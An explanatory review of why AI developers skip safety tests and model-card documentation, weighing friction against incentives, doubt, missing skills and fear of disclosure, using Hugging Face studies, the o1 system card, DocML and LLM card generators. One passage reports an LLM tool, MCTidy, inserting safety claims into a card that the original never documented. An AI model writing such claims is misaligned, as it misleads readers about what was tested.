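# Friction and defaults in AI engineers' use of safety evaluations and documentation

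## The practices, the friction hypothesis and its rivals

Before releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model, its developers can test it for dangerous abilities, ask people to attack it, and publish what they found along with a description of the model. Many do little of this. Some developers release models with almost empty description pages, and some of the largest companies have published their safety reports late or not at all. One explanation is that developers gain little from the work, or would rather not see the results in print. A more mundane one is friction, meaning the time, effort, delay and interruption that a practice imposes on the person who must carry it out. The remedy depends on the explanation. A better tool, or a test that runs unless somebody switches it off, can remove friction, but neither does much to change the behavior of a company that would prefer not to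 know the results.

### The practices and who carries them out

A model card is a short document, published with a model, in which the developer sets out its intended uses, training, test results and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* while at Google. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, running from basic details (who built the model, when, under what licence) to ethical considerations and caveats. Some sections take much more work than others. Naming the licence takes a minute, but the quantitative analysis requires results broken down by groups such as age and skin type, and by combinations of them, so someone has to find suitable test data and run the model on it. Under the proposal, developers could withhold proprietary training techniques, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that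 details of the training data might be impossible to provide. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found that many leave whole sections empty.

A system card is the longer report on safety tests and safeguards that a frontier developer, meaning a company building the most capable models, publishes at release. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger Zvi, goes section by section through the card for o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024. The card included tests of whether the model refuses forbidden requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones that sound bad (such as how to "kill", or stop, a Python process), how well it resists known tricks for getting around its rules, and how much it could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

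A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or will do something harmful, rather than how useful it is. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. Others are uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In red teaming, people or software try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. An evaluation suite packages a set of tests with the software to run and score them, so that each team doesn't have to build its own.

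Who does this work depends on the size of the organisation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the older studies, motivated individuals did most of the documentation informally. In the newer ones, designated staff often do it, and a few have it among their performance targets. But companies still assign engineers to building the model first, and whoever tests it usually has to fit into a product team's schedule.

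At a frontier developer, several groups take part in safety evaluations. Staff test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. Outsiders may get temporary access before launch, as the American and British government safety institutes did for the joint tests in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Someone then has to judge the results. For the later models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the evaluations for severe risks and determined that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold. The card normally comes out with the model, so if a test is unfinished on launch day, the developer must either delay the launch or publish the card without the results.

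### Four levels of uptake

Uptake of safety testing has four levels: whether people do the work at all, whether they do it completely, whether they do it well, and whether anyone acts on the result. Asking only whether a developer does safety testing is too coarse, because a tool that makes the work easier may get more of it done without improving its quality.

Developers can run an evaluation without running it well or describing it fully. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems for how fully they described the circumstances of the testing, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86, and no report described the testing completely. The scores measured only the thoroughness of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found practitioners running every fairness metric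 in a toolkit without understanding them, then picking some to argue that their model was fair. OpenAI did act on some of its results for o1. It rated the model a "medium" risk for persuasion, then trained it to refuse some political persuasion tasks.

### The o1 release and "researcher pain"

The bluntest statement of the friction hypothesis also concerns the o1 card. Soon after o1's release on December 5, 2024, the analyst Dylan Patel noticed that in OpenAI's own figures it scored worse on many tests than o1-preview, the earlier version it was replacing. An OpenAI engineer who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks had not used the release version. OpenAI had run the tests under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

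Someone asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that staff now had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, more than to show off what it could do. Zvi thought this defeated the purpose. A test that a model fails gives only a lower bound on its abilities, and the bound is looser still if the tested model is weaker than the released one. Zvi asked OpenAI which parts of the card applied to the released model and had no substantive reply two days later. It remained unclear exactly which results were affected, and the outside evaluator METR, for example, may well have had the final version.

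In the online discussion that followed, one commentator read Roon's remark as a confession that the tests were a nuisance to run. The commentator argued that testing is voluntary, and that the researchers are racing other companies and believe the model in front of them cannot cause a catastrophe. If critics ask them to spend days on tests they consider excessive, they will rush the work, and shaming them will not help much. The commentator concluded that safety researchers should treat "researcher pain" as a measure of a test's quality and design tests so painless that even a sceptic would not mind running them, because a test offers no protection, however good it is, if nobody runs it.

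The argument is good, but Roon's remark only partly supports it. Having more cards to write is friction. Rapid progress is time pressure, which is related but results from the launch dates someone at the company chose. The comment about certifying a model rather than showing it off suggests a belief that rough results were good enough, and making the work easier would not change that belief. The comment also hints at an incentive, since a high score on a capability test advertises the model, whereas a completed safety test mostly just lets work on it continue. A few informal posts by one employee are not enough to show which of these mattered most.

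OpenAI was more open about this with a later model, o3-mini. The *o3 mini system card*, published in January 2025, listed two checkpoints and specified which tests had used each. OpenAI ran the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants on a near-final version, and everything else on the model it launched. The tests it did not repeat were thus ones that needed people, which are slow and expensive to redo. The friction hypothesis would predict this, but OpenAI also judged that the changes between the two versions were too small to matter, and it may have been right.

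### A decision rule

A simple rule helps to sort these motives. An engineer does a piece of safety work when

pL + r > c

Here p is the chance that the test finds something worth acting on, L is the loss that finding it would spare the engineer, r is the reward or penalty from other people for doing the work, and c is the effort and delay the work involves. The expression is a way to keep track of what a proposed remedy changes, not a calculation that anyone performs.

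Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to test a chatbot for leaks of customers' personal data. The numbers here are invented, and all values are in hours of the engineer's time. The test has a 5% chance of finding a leak, and finding it now would save 100 hours of emergency repairs later, so pL is 5. A colleague's gratitude is worth another hour, so r is 1 and the test is worth 6 hours in total. The engineer skips the test if setting it up by hand takes 16 hours, but runs it if a packaged version lowers c to 2, even though the engineer's motives are the same in both cases.

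Now suppose the result must go into a public model card and the engineer's manager will resent any bad news just before a launch, so that r is −10. The left side is then 5 − 10 = −5, and the engineer skips the test even if it takes no time. A penalty for skipping, worth 6 hours, would raise the total to 1, which is enough for a test that takes no time but not for the 2-hour version. So friction can matter a good deal even where incentives are the main problem, but only after somebody has dealt with the incentives.

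A small change extends the model to defaults, meaning what happens if the person does nothing. If a test runs automatically and takes none of the engineer's time, but switching it off takes k hours, the engineer leaves it on as long as pL + r is greater than −k. In the example with the resentful manager, the engineer would switch the test off if the switch took ten minutes to find, but would leave it on if switching it off needed a week of approvals.

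L counts only what the engineer stands to lose. Harm to strangers counts only if it leads to a repair bill, a reprimand or a bad conscience for the engineer, so a test can be well worth running for society and still fail the rule. c depends on the schedule as well as on the test, since two days of testing are a much heavier burden just before a launch than in the middle of a project. A company's incentives can therefore show up as friction for its engineers. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, made roughly this complaint when he resigned in October 2026. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports his view that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that he blames the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A faster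 test would help staff in that position, but so would a later launch date, which only management can grant.

### The rival explanations

According to the incentive explanation, engineers or firms skip a practice, however easy it is, because they gain little from it or could lose by it. In the rule, r is near zero or negative, and most of the harm falls on others. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, who decide what a software team builds next, and surveyed 303 people in product management roles about their use of generative AI. One interviewee said that promotions depend on shipping products, so stopping a product for safety reasons means giving up the promotion.

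The survey offers some support for both the friction and the incentive explanations. Practices that one person can carry out with little effort were the most common. Of the respondents, 46.9% had taken steps to protect private data, compared with 30.7% who had used documentation or similar means of transparency and 14.2% who had done any red teaming. Clear incentives at work had no statistically significant link with privacy steps or documentation, but the odds of red teaming were about 14 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI. People seem to do low-effort work out of individual goodwill and high-effort work when the organisation asks for it, which largely fits the rule. However, these are correlations from a single survey, and a company that cares about safety may both write a policy and fund red teaming. When asked what stood in their way, 77% of respondents picked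 a lack of clarity about what responsible use looks like, while only 37% picked a lack of incentives. The list did not include tedium or bad timing, and 46% picked the nearest option, a lack of resources or tools.

Doubt that a test is worth running is a different case, because p looks close to zero. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had already done much of what the friction hypothesis recommends. Its governance team had written templates, workflows and step-by-step instructions, but data scientists mostly ignored them. One filled in the parts of a template about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation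 made them mandatory. Nahar and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was motivation, not a shortage of guidance or tools.

The researchers then tried to change the engineers' sense of p. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, some read surprising, concrete stories about harm that a system like their own might cause, such as an elevator-maintenance model that neglects the one elevator a disabled employee depends on. Those who read these stories spent ten times as long looking for possible harms as participants who read blander ones, and came up with more kinds of harm. This is evidence that perceived relevance matters when effort stays the same. However, the experiment took place in a study session without a deadline, and the observations come from one organisation.

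Sometimes the doubt is justified. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI described its standard test for forbidden content as relatively saturated, because recent models scored close to perfectly and the results no longer gave a useful signal. The company had kept publishing the scores while it built a harder set. A test with p near zero can survive if it costs little to run, and an excellent score can also help keep it in use.

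Missing skills are harder to tell apart from friction, because both make the work slow. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for the work, even when it was their job. In one, participants tried to remove bias from a model by deleting the column for sex. That takes seconds but does not work, because other data can reveal the same information. A quicker tool would not have prevented the mistake. Missing access is a similar barrier for outsiders. When METR tested o1, it estimated that some 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, caused by things like the model misusing the tools provided. METR did not know what tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on, an obstacle only OpenAI could have removed.

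Finally, a developer may fear the result. A written finding that a model gives dangerous advice can turn up later in a lawsuit or a newspaper, and skipping the test avoids creating that record. Developers may also want to keep their methods from competitors. Staufer and colleagues note that companies under evaluation, in AI as elsewhere, have strong incentives to game audits and to influence what the reports contain. Direct evidence that fear leads firms to skip tests is hard to find, since a firm with that motive has every reason not to mention it. Running a test and publishing it are also separate decisions. The value of r may be harmless for running the test but terrible for publishing it, so an empty section in a card does not prove that nobody did the test.

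### What each explanation predicts

These explanations part ways when the work becomes cheaper and everything else stays as it was.

| Explanation | Term in the rule | If the work becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | c is high | People do more of it, whatever it reveals |
| Weak incentives | r is low or negative; L falls on others | Flattering items fill up; cheap but unflattering ones stay blank |
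| Doubt about the value | p looks close to zero | People run the test once it is almost free, then ignore the result |
| Missing skills or access | c is out of reach, or p falls because the test is done badly | More work, of no better quality |
| Fear of liability or disclosure | r is very negative once a result is on record | Private testing may grow; publication does not |

The most useful evidence therefore concerns items that are quick to complete but awkward to reveal. *Audit Cards* provides some early evidence of this kind. Reports averaged 1.25 out of 2 for describing what a test covered, which takes some writing. They averaged 0.15 for stating how the company chose its evaluators and who paid them, which takes a sentence or two, and 0.35 for stating the level of access and the resources that evaluators had. If effort alone explained the scores, the ranking would be closer to the opposite.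 Awkwardness is not the only other possible explanation, though. The people who wrote these reports had no form with a field for conflicts of interest, and some may never have thought to mention them. Adding the field would take almost no effort, and if it then stayed blank, friction would be a poor explanation.

Such trials are rare in AI. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that reducing the effort involved would win more support for responsible AI work, as would long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. But 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. An engineer who tells an interviewer that there was no time may be describing friction or giving the most acceptable of several reasons.

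## Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts millions of models under loose documentation rules, so its model pages show what developers write when they don't have to. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a public page. If the folder contains a text file named README.md, the page displays it as the "model card". *Model Cards*, the company's guide for people who upload models, links to a template and to instructions for each section.

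*Building a model card*, a page in Hugging Face's course for developers, states that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". It recommends filling in as many sections as possible, but developers can leave out any of them. A developer who doesn't write a card therefore publishes the model without one, unless the upload software adds it.

Hugging Face makes the metadata at the top of a model card much easier to fill in than the free text below it. The metadata consists of short labelled entries, such as the language, licence, training dataset and base model (the existing model that the developer adapted). Hugging Face provides an editing form with a drop-down list of common licences and autocomplete fields, and many software libraries add entries automatically at upload. The entries also help people find the model, because the site's search filters use them. Limitations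 and risks belong in the free text, which the filters don't use.

Hugging Face has also tried to make the free-text sections easier to write. Its *User Studies*, published in 2022, surveyed eight people, including two machine learning engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, who ranked the sections on uses and on risks and limitations as the hardest to write. The company then built a web form for writing cards that inserts suggested text about bias, risks and limitations, based on the cards of popular models of the same type. It reports that the suggested text increased the number of cards, but gives no figures and no comparison group. Suggested text could also fill a section without giving any information about the particular model.

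### The cards in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* counted 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. The paper's text also gives 44.2%, which does not match its own counts. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads and averaged about 13 times as many downloads as those without. The cards came from 6,392 of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded models, so more than two thirds of the accounts had no card on any of their models.

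The researchers searched each card's headings and text for keywords to see which sections had any content. They also estimated how each section's fill rate changed from week to week, controlling for model type.

| Section | Fill rate, all cards | Fill rate, 100 most downloaded models | Weekly change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | +0.23 |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | −0.28 |
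| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | −0.08 |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | +0.02 |

The high rate for training fits the friction hypothesis, since somebody who has just trained a model can paste the settings from a script. The low rate for limitations fits both friction and incentives, since the section is hard to write and unflattering. Developers reported evaluation results about as rarely as limitations, which is harder to explain by incentives because good test scores advertise a model. The keyword search may have missed some results, though, because the researchers removed tables before analysing the text.

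*What's documented in AI?* interprets the falling share of model cards that discuss limitations as a growing reluctance to discuss them. The other trends make an influx of imitative models a more likely cause. The share with instructions for getting started fell even faster, by 0.31 points a week, and developers have no reason to withhold those. The share with citations also fell. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, and the new ones probably had sparser cards overall.

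A filled section may still contain little information. The researchers grouped the sentences in each section by topic and found that 30.1% of the limitations sections with any content covered limits of the data and 27.2% covered limits of the model. Disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is not a clinical diagnostic tool, appeared in 11.6%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share was 89.2%. A disclaimer is quick to write and shifts responsibility to the user, so a developer has a selfish reason to publish one even though it is unflattering.

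### What a machine can fill in

In these data, the environmental section comes closest to a natural test of defaults. Only 639 cards had one. In 542 of them, or 84.8%, the text matched a template from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card, including a figure for the carbon dioxide emitted during training. People may have written the other 97 sections themselves, which is about 0.3% of all cards. Automatic text thus raised the share of cards with an environmental section from 0.3% to 2.0% without requiring more interest in emissions.

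This is good evidence that a default can get a neglected item into a card, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for safety information. A carbon figure for a small model is rarely embarrassing, so the users of these tools had little motive to delete it. The program that ran the training can also work out that figure by itself, along with the training settings, the software library and the score on the user's test data. It can't determine who will use the model or what would count as harm to them. It could run a standard bias test, but only after somebody had chosen the test and decided which results are bad.

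The tools also determined only whether the section existed. The data do not show that developers read the carbon figure or trained their next model differently because of it.

### An experiment with 42 models

The same researchers tested whether a good card attracts users. They picked 42 models that ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One researcher, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged 597 words, about three times the length of a typical card on the site, and took an average of 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of November 7, 2022 and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged.

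They then compared downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group, so that a general rise or fall in traffic cancels out. As a regression it is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the new cards went up. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and P is 1 for the weeks afterwards and 0 for the weeks before. β₂ is then the change in models without new cards, and β₃ is the extra change in models with them.

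In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%). Downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.01). In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.2 percentage points).

*What's documented in AI?* suggests that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but this is not very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison group should have accounted for most of any holiday dip anyway. The researchers also point to the small samples, which is a better explanation. With 16 models, a few that happened to become popular that month could produce much of the rise. The result is compatible with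 either a useful reward for writing a card or almost none.

The experiment measured how users respond to cards, which is part of r, the decision rule's term for the reward from other people. It also quantified c, the effort. It did not test whether developers write more cards when the work gets easier, because the researchers did all the work for them.

### Why developers skipped a 40-minute task

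In October 2022, 42,859 models had no card. At 40 minutes each, documenting all of them would have taken about 28,600 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person, but that averages about 84 minutes for each account that had uploaded a model. The card produced in 40 minutes was also unusually long. At the same pace, one of average length would take 13 minutes.

Thirteen minutes is not much for somebody who has spent days on a model, so effort alone seems a poor explanation for missing cards. But for most uploads, a card may have had no benefit. People use the site to store experiments, coursework and intermediate versions as well as finished models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at 967,002 models that were at least six months old and large enough to contain real model files. Fewer than 7% had received two or more likes. If nobody is going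 to use a model, a card isn't worth even a few minutes, and skipping it is neither laziness nor concealment.

This cannot explain why the models in the experiment had almost no documentation, since they were among the most downloaded on the site. A card would mainly have helped strangers, as the developers already had the downloads. Some developers may also have moved on to other projects, and others may have put the details in a paper and seen no need to repeat them.

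The 40-minute figure probably also understates the effort for an ordinary developer, because the person who wrote the cards knew the format well and wrote one after another. A first-time writer has to learn what belongs in each section, and Hugging Face's respondents found the sections on uses and risks hardest. Forty minutes is enough to describe known results, but hardly enough to run the group-by-group tests that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A developer who has never tested for bias can still write an honest card in that time, but its section on bias will say only that no tests were done.

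### More cards, with little about safety

Cards have become much more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models and found cards for 67.04% of them, up from 42.8% in 2022. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

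Some of this growth came from software. Laufer and colleagues traced which models developers had adapted from others, and found that about 30% of the adapted models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The phrase appeared mostly in cards for models made by fine-tuning, which means training a model further, or with adapters, which are small add-ons. The researchers concluded that the text was probably a by-product of the software libraries used for those jobs. They also found that adapted models nearly always had a card, but Hugging Face identifies which model another came from mainly through the card's metadata, so an adapted model without a card would often not have shown up as adapted.

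About 613,000 of the models in that count still had no card. At 40 minutes each, writing the missing cards would take more than 400,000 hours, so only software could plausibly close the gap.

The number of cards with useful safety content is harder to establish, because researchers have looked at different models and applied very different standards. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) counted how often evaluation and risks were documented among models that were ready to use in June 2024. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to extract standard fields from the pages of models with more than 100 downloads. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 cards on whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

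| Measurement | Models or cards examined | Finding on safety content |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 models | 2.2% document risks; 15.9% document evaluation |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | 16.7% state technical limitations; 9.8% have a safety-risk assessment |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | About 65% address safety evaluation, often superficially |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models | 75.2% have "safety-specific fields" |

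The high figure of 75.2% deserves the least weight. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords including "capabilities", "availability", "interact" and "environment", which all appear in cards that have nothing to do with safety. They themselves call the safety sections weak. Many cards contain a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no account of what anyone tested or how the model failed.

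Some of the low figures may also be unreliable. The program that Erfan and colleagues used found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but many cards on the site have a section on uses, so the program probably missed them. It also found a description for nearly every model but a meaningful one for only 0.22%, which may be partly due to program error too. The figure for limitations is more believable because it is close to the 17.4% of cards that had a limitations section in 2022. The two counts cover different sets of models, but there's no sign that limitations sections have become more common as cards have.

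*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation frameworks. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, training or results, but only six assessed the risks of using the model, four of them praised cards and two trending ones. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original model card format may be partly to blame, because it put a vaguely defined section on ethical considerations near the end.

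### What gets rewarded

Developers would have a reason to spend time describing risks candidly if doing so made their models more popular. Wu and colleagues compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words compared with 234. The popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Card length was the best single predictor of popularity among the features they tested. But a developer may write a long card because a model is already popular, and a well-funded laboratory may produce both good models and good cards.

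The length of a card is also different from its safety content. Among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between downloads and the number of words about safety and governance. The developer mattered much more. Cards for models from Meta and Google had many such words, while those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, had few. All 500 models were popular, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Still, the pattern suggests that users reward a card that helps them run the model, and that the rest of the card's content depends on the habits of the organisation that wrote it.

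Competition may even discourage developers from documenting risks. Chakraborti and colleagues studied 789 models that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face based on test scores. Models with higher scores were less likely to have documentation of risks and limitations. Among a broader set of 7,902 models, by contrast, those that reported evaluations were more likely to document risks as well. Incentives would explain the leaderboard result, since rank depends only on the score and competitors therefore spend their time on improving it. The study cannot rule out that the highest-scoring models came from people who document less for other reasons, for example because they submit many small variations on the same model. In either case, a writing tool would do little for a developer who cares only about leaderboard rank.

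Having a paper seems to make developers more likely to document a model's limitations. In the data from Erfan and colleagues, 49% of models that linked a paper and named a dataset also stated technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither. Researchers who have written a paper can often copy its paragraph on limitations, which takes less effort than writing a new one. Their profession also expects them to state limitations. These data do not show which reason matters more.

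### Incomplete and outdated

Programmers have complained for decades about documentation that is incomplete or out of date, and model cards have both problems. Wu and colleagues review research on ordinary software, which found that README files and source code changed together in mature projects and that projects with more complete README files had more engaged communities. Those projects have maintainers who return to the same code for years. By contrast, Mamirov and colleagues observe that AI developers rarely update their documentation after a major change to a model's abilities or safeguards. They also found 947 different section names in the 100 cards they studied, including 97 for information about usage, so readers who know what to look for may still struggle to find it.

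The problem is worse for adapted models. Laufer and colleagues found that their cards are on average about half as long as those of the models they came from. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so safety results copied from the original card might no longer be true, even though copying would take seconds and make the new card look far more complete. The template that Chae and colleagues propose for open models therefore asks developers to repeat the safety tests after any significant modification. This requires much more than 40 minutes of writing, and the people who adapt models often have the least time and money for it.

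## Prompting and automating documentation

Hugging Face offers its form and suggested text when a developer uploads a model, usually after work on it has finished. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried prompting developers while they were still writing the code. They first audited existing model cards, then built DocML, a tool to fill the gaps they found.

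### An audit of 132 documents

The audit covered 50 cards for popular models on Hugging Face, 28 cards from companies and 24 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For comparison, the researchers added 30 ordinary README files from GitHub, for models whose developers had not mentioned model cards. They turned the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues into 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document explains when not to use the model. A document got a yes if it gave the information, even in little detail. The raters mostly ignored linked papers, and 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising it, so a reader who followed the links could have found more than the raters did.

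Even by this lenient standard, 18 of the 22 items appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% named uses to avoid, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements of them. On bias, one company's card said only that the developers had tried to avoid it by leaving out demographic data. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people and bags in images was far more useful, warning that the model might struggle with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes.

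The Hugging Face cards were on average no more complete than the ordinary GitHub files, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias, despite the site's "model card" label and tutorial. Bhat and colleagues concluded that promotion alone is not enough. Development teams sacrifice documentation to more pressing priorities, such as getting to market quickly, and a label and a tutorial don't change those priorities. Companies, and GitHub developers who had chosen the model card format themselves, did better on items such as uses to avoid. The researchers suggest that these groups had either explicit requirements or their own motivation.

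This comparison can't show that promotion had no effect, because nobody knows what the Hugging Face cards would have looked like without it. The ordinary GitHub files also came from only three types of model. But the audit also gives some reason to doubt that convenience will solve the problem. In 2020 Google released a free Model Card Toolkit, which copies statistics from a developer's code into a card. The researchers found only one public GitHub repository that used it, though companies may have used it privately. They suspect that it was little help with the sections that need a person to write about intentions and ethics.

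### How DocML works

DocML is an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write notebooks that combine code, results and notes. Clicking a button opens a side panel that lists the sections of a model card, including the empty ones. When the user clicks "edit" next to a section, DocML creates a text cell for it in the notebook, so the card and the notebook share the same text. Hovering over a section's title shows a short description of what belongs there, and links beside the title lead to good cards for other models.

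DocML also links the text to the code. It recognises common programming commands and uses them to label pieces of code by stage, such as data cleaning or model training. The user can correct the labels, then jump from a section of the card to the code it describes. When the user exports the card, DocML lists any empty sections and suggests filling them in.

With these features, users don't have to remember the sections, search for the relevant code or keep two documents consistent, but they still have to do all the writing and thinking. DocML modestly lowers c, the effort term in the decision rule. It works mainly by drawing the user's attention to a neglected subject while they can still change the model.

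### The experiment

Bhat and colleagues randomly divided 16 people with notebook experience into two groups of eight, only one of which used DocML. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and completing the card, then about 20 more building a new model and updating the card to match.

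Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, compared with none of the eight without it. One of the three described how the model might affect two particular groups of people, and the other two noted that its training had used race and ethnicity.

Chance could easily have produced this difference. Suppose that three of the 16 people would have written about ethics whichever group they were in. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that random assignment would put all three in the DocML group:

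C(8,3) / C(16,3) = 56/560 = 0.1

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The opposite result, with all three in the other group, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With groups this small, if none of the others wrote about ethics, five of the eight DocML users would have had to do so for p to fall below 0.05. Because of a technical fault, one of the three gained access to DocML only at the end of the second task. Counting that person as having worked without the tool changes the result to two of seven against one of nine and raises p to 0.55.

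DocML didn't make people better at finding mistakes. Its users fixed nine of the planted contradictions in total, and the other group fixed ten. DocML users also tended to add fewer new sections. But six of the eight read the section descriptions, and most kept the card and the notebook consistent, which most of the other group didn't do.

The researchers warn that the experiment shows little about nudging in daily work, because both groups had just read about model cards in a questionnaire. That reminder may have narrowed the gap between the groups, so DocML could do more for people who have forgotten that model cards exist. But its prompts could also lose their effect over time, because people learn to dismiss a warning they see every day. The participants also had no launch date to meet and no manager who would dislike an honest answer, so the experiment could not test whether prompts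 still work when incentives are against them.

### Letting a language model write the card

A language model can also write the documentation. An early study, *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023), tested several language models on 20 questions about 25 AI models and found that they answered badly. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CardGen, which answers 31 questions about a model from its research paper and GitHub README. For each question, a language model picks the sections that look relevant and makes up a provisional answer. CardGen then searches those sections for passages that resemble this answer, and the language model uses them to write the final answer.

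Human raters then scored the cards for 50 models. Cards written by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the language models tested, scored 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for cards written by people. The human-written cards scored slightly higher for accuracy, at 6.66 to 6.56. The generated cards typically ran to more than 4,000 words, which makes their high completeness score less impressive. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score how well the source passages supported each answer. Claude 3 Opus received 85 out of 100 for summaries of test results but 71 for bias, risks and limitations.

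*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in ten newer language models, mostly small or cheap ones. The language models wrote cards from research papers, and the researchers compared these with reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets. On average, the language models filled in more than 70% of the expected fields on explicit subjects, such as a model's basic details, but less than half on abstract ones, such as ethics. The best language model rarely invented anything, but it left out 21% of the expected fields in model cards. Language models had also written the reference cards, and one of them was among the ten tested, so the comparison partly measures agreement between language models. However, two human experts rated a sample of 100 reference cards and preferred them to unedited drafts.

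Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) report the most detailed test so far in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They took 48 popular models with long cards, removed the cards, and had MCGenie, a program that uses Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, write new ones from the remaining files and any associated papers. Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, judged 26 of the new cards (54%) to be free of errors and found one to three incorrect sections in each of the other 22. The researchers did not check these verdicts by hand.

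Generating more cards would not necessarily produce more cards that discuss ethics. MCGenie had instructions to write "Insufficient information" where the files held no answer, and it left the ethics section empty in 15 of the 48 cards, compared with 13 of the originals. It also depended heavily on research papers. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, MCGenie left 18 of the 26 ethics sections empty. This is a serious limitation because data from Erfan and colleagues suggest that models without papers tend to have poor cards already.

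An empty section is still better than an invented one, which can mislead readers. The same researchers built a second program, MCTidy, which was only supposed to move the text of existing cards into standard sections, but it added or misinterpreted material in the ethics sections of 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of what an ethics section should contain. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a Chinese language model, it inserted broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not document.

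Stronger language models are now available and would probably make fewer mistakes than these, but no model can find results in the files for a safety test that nobody ran.

### Coding agents often leave documentation out

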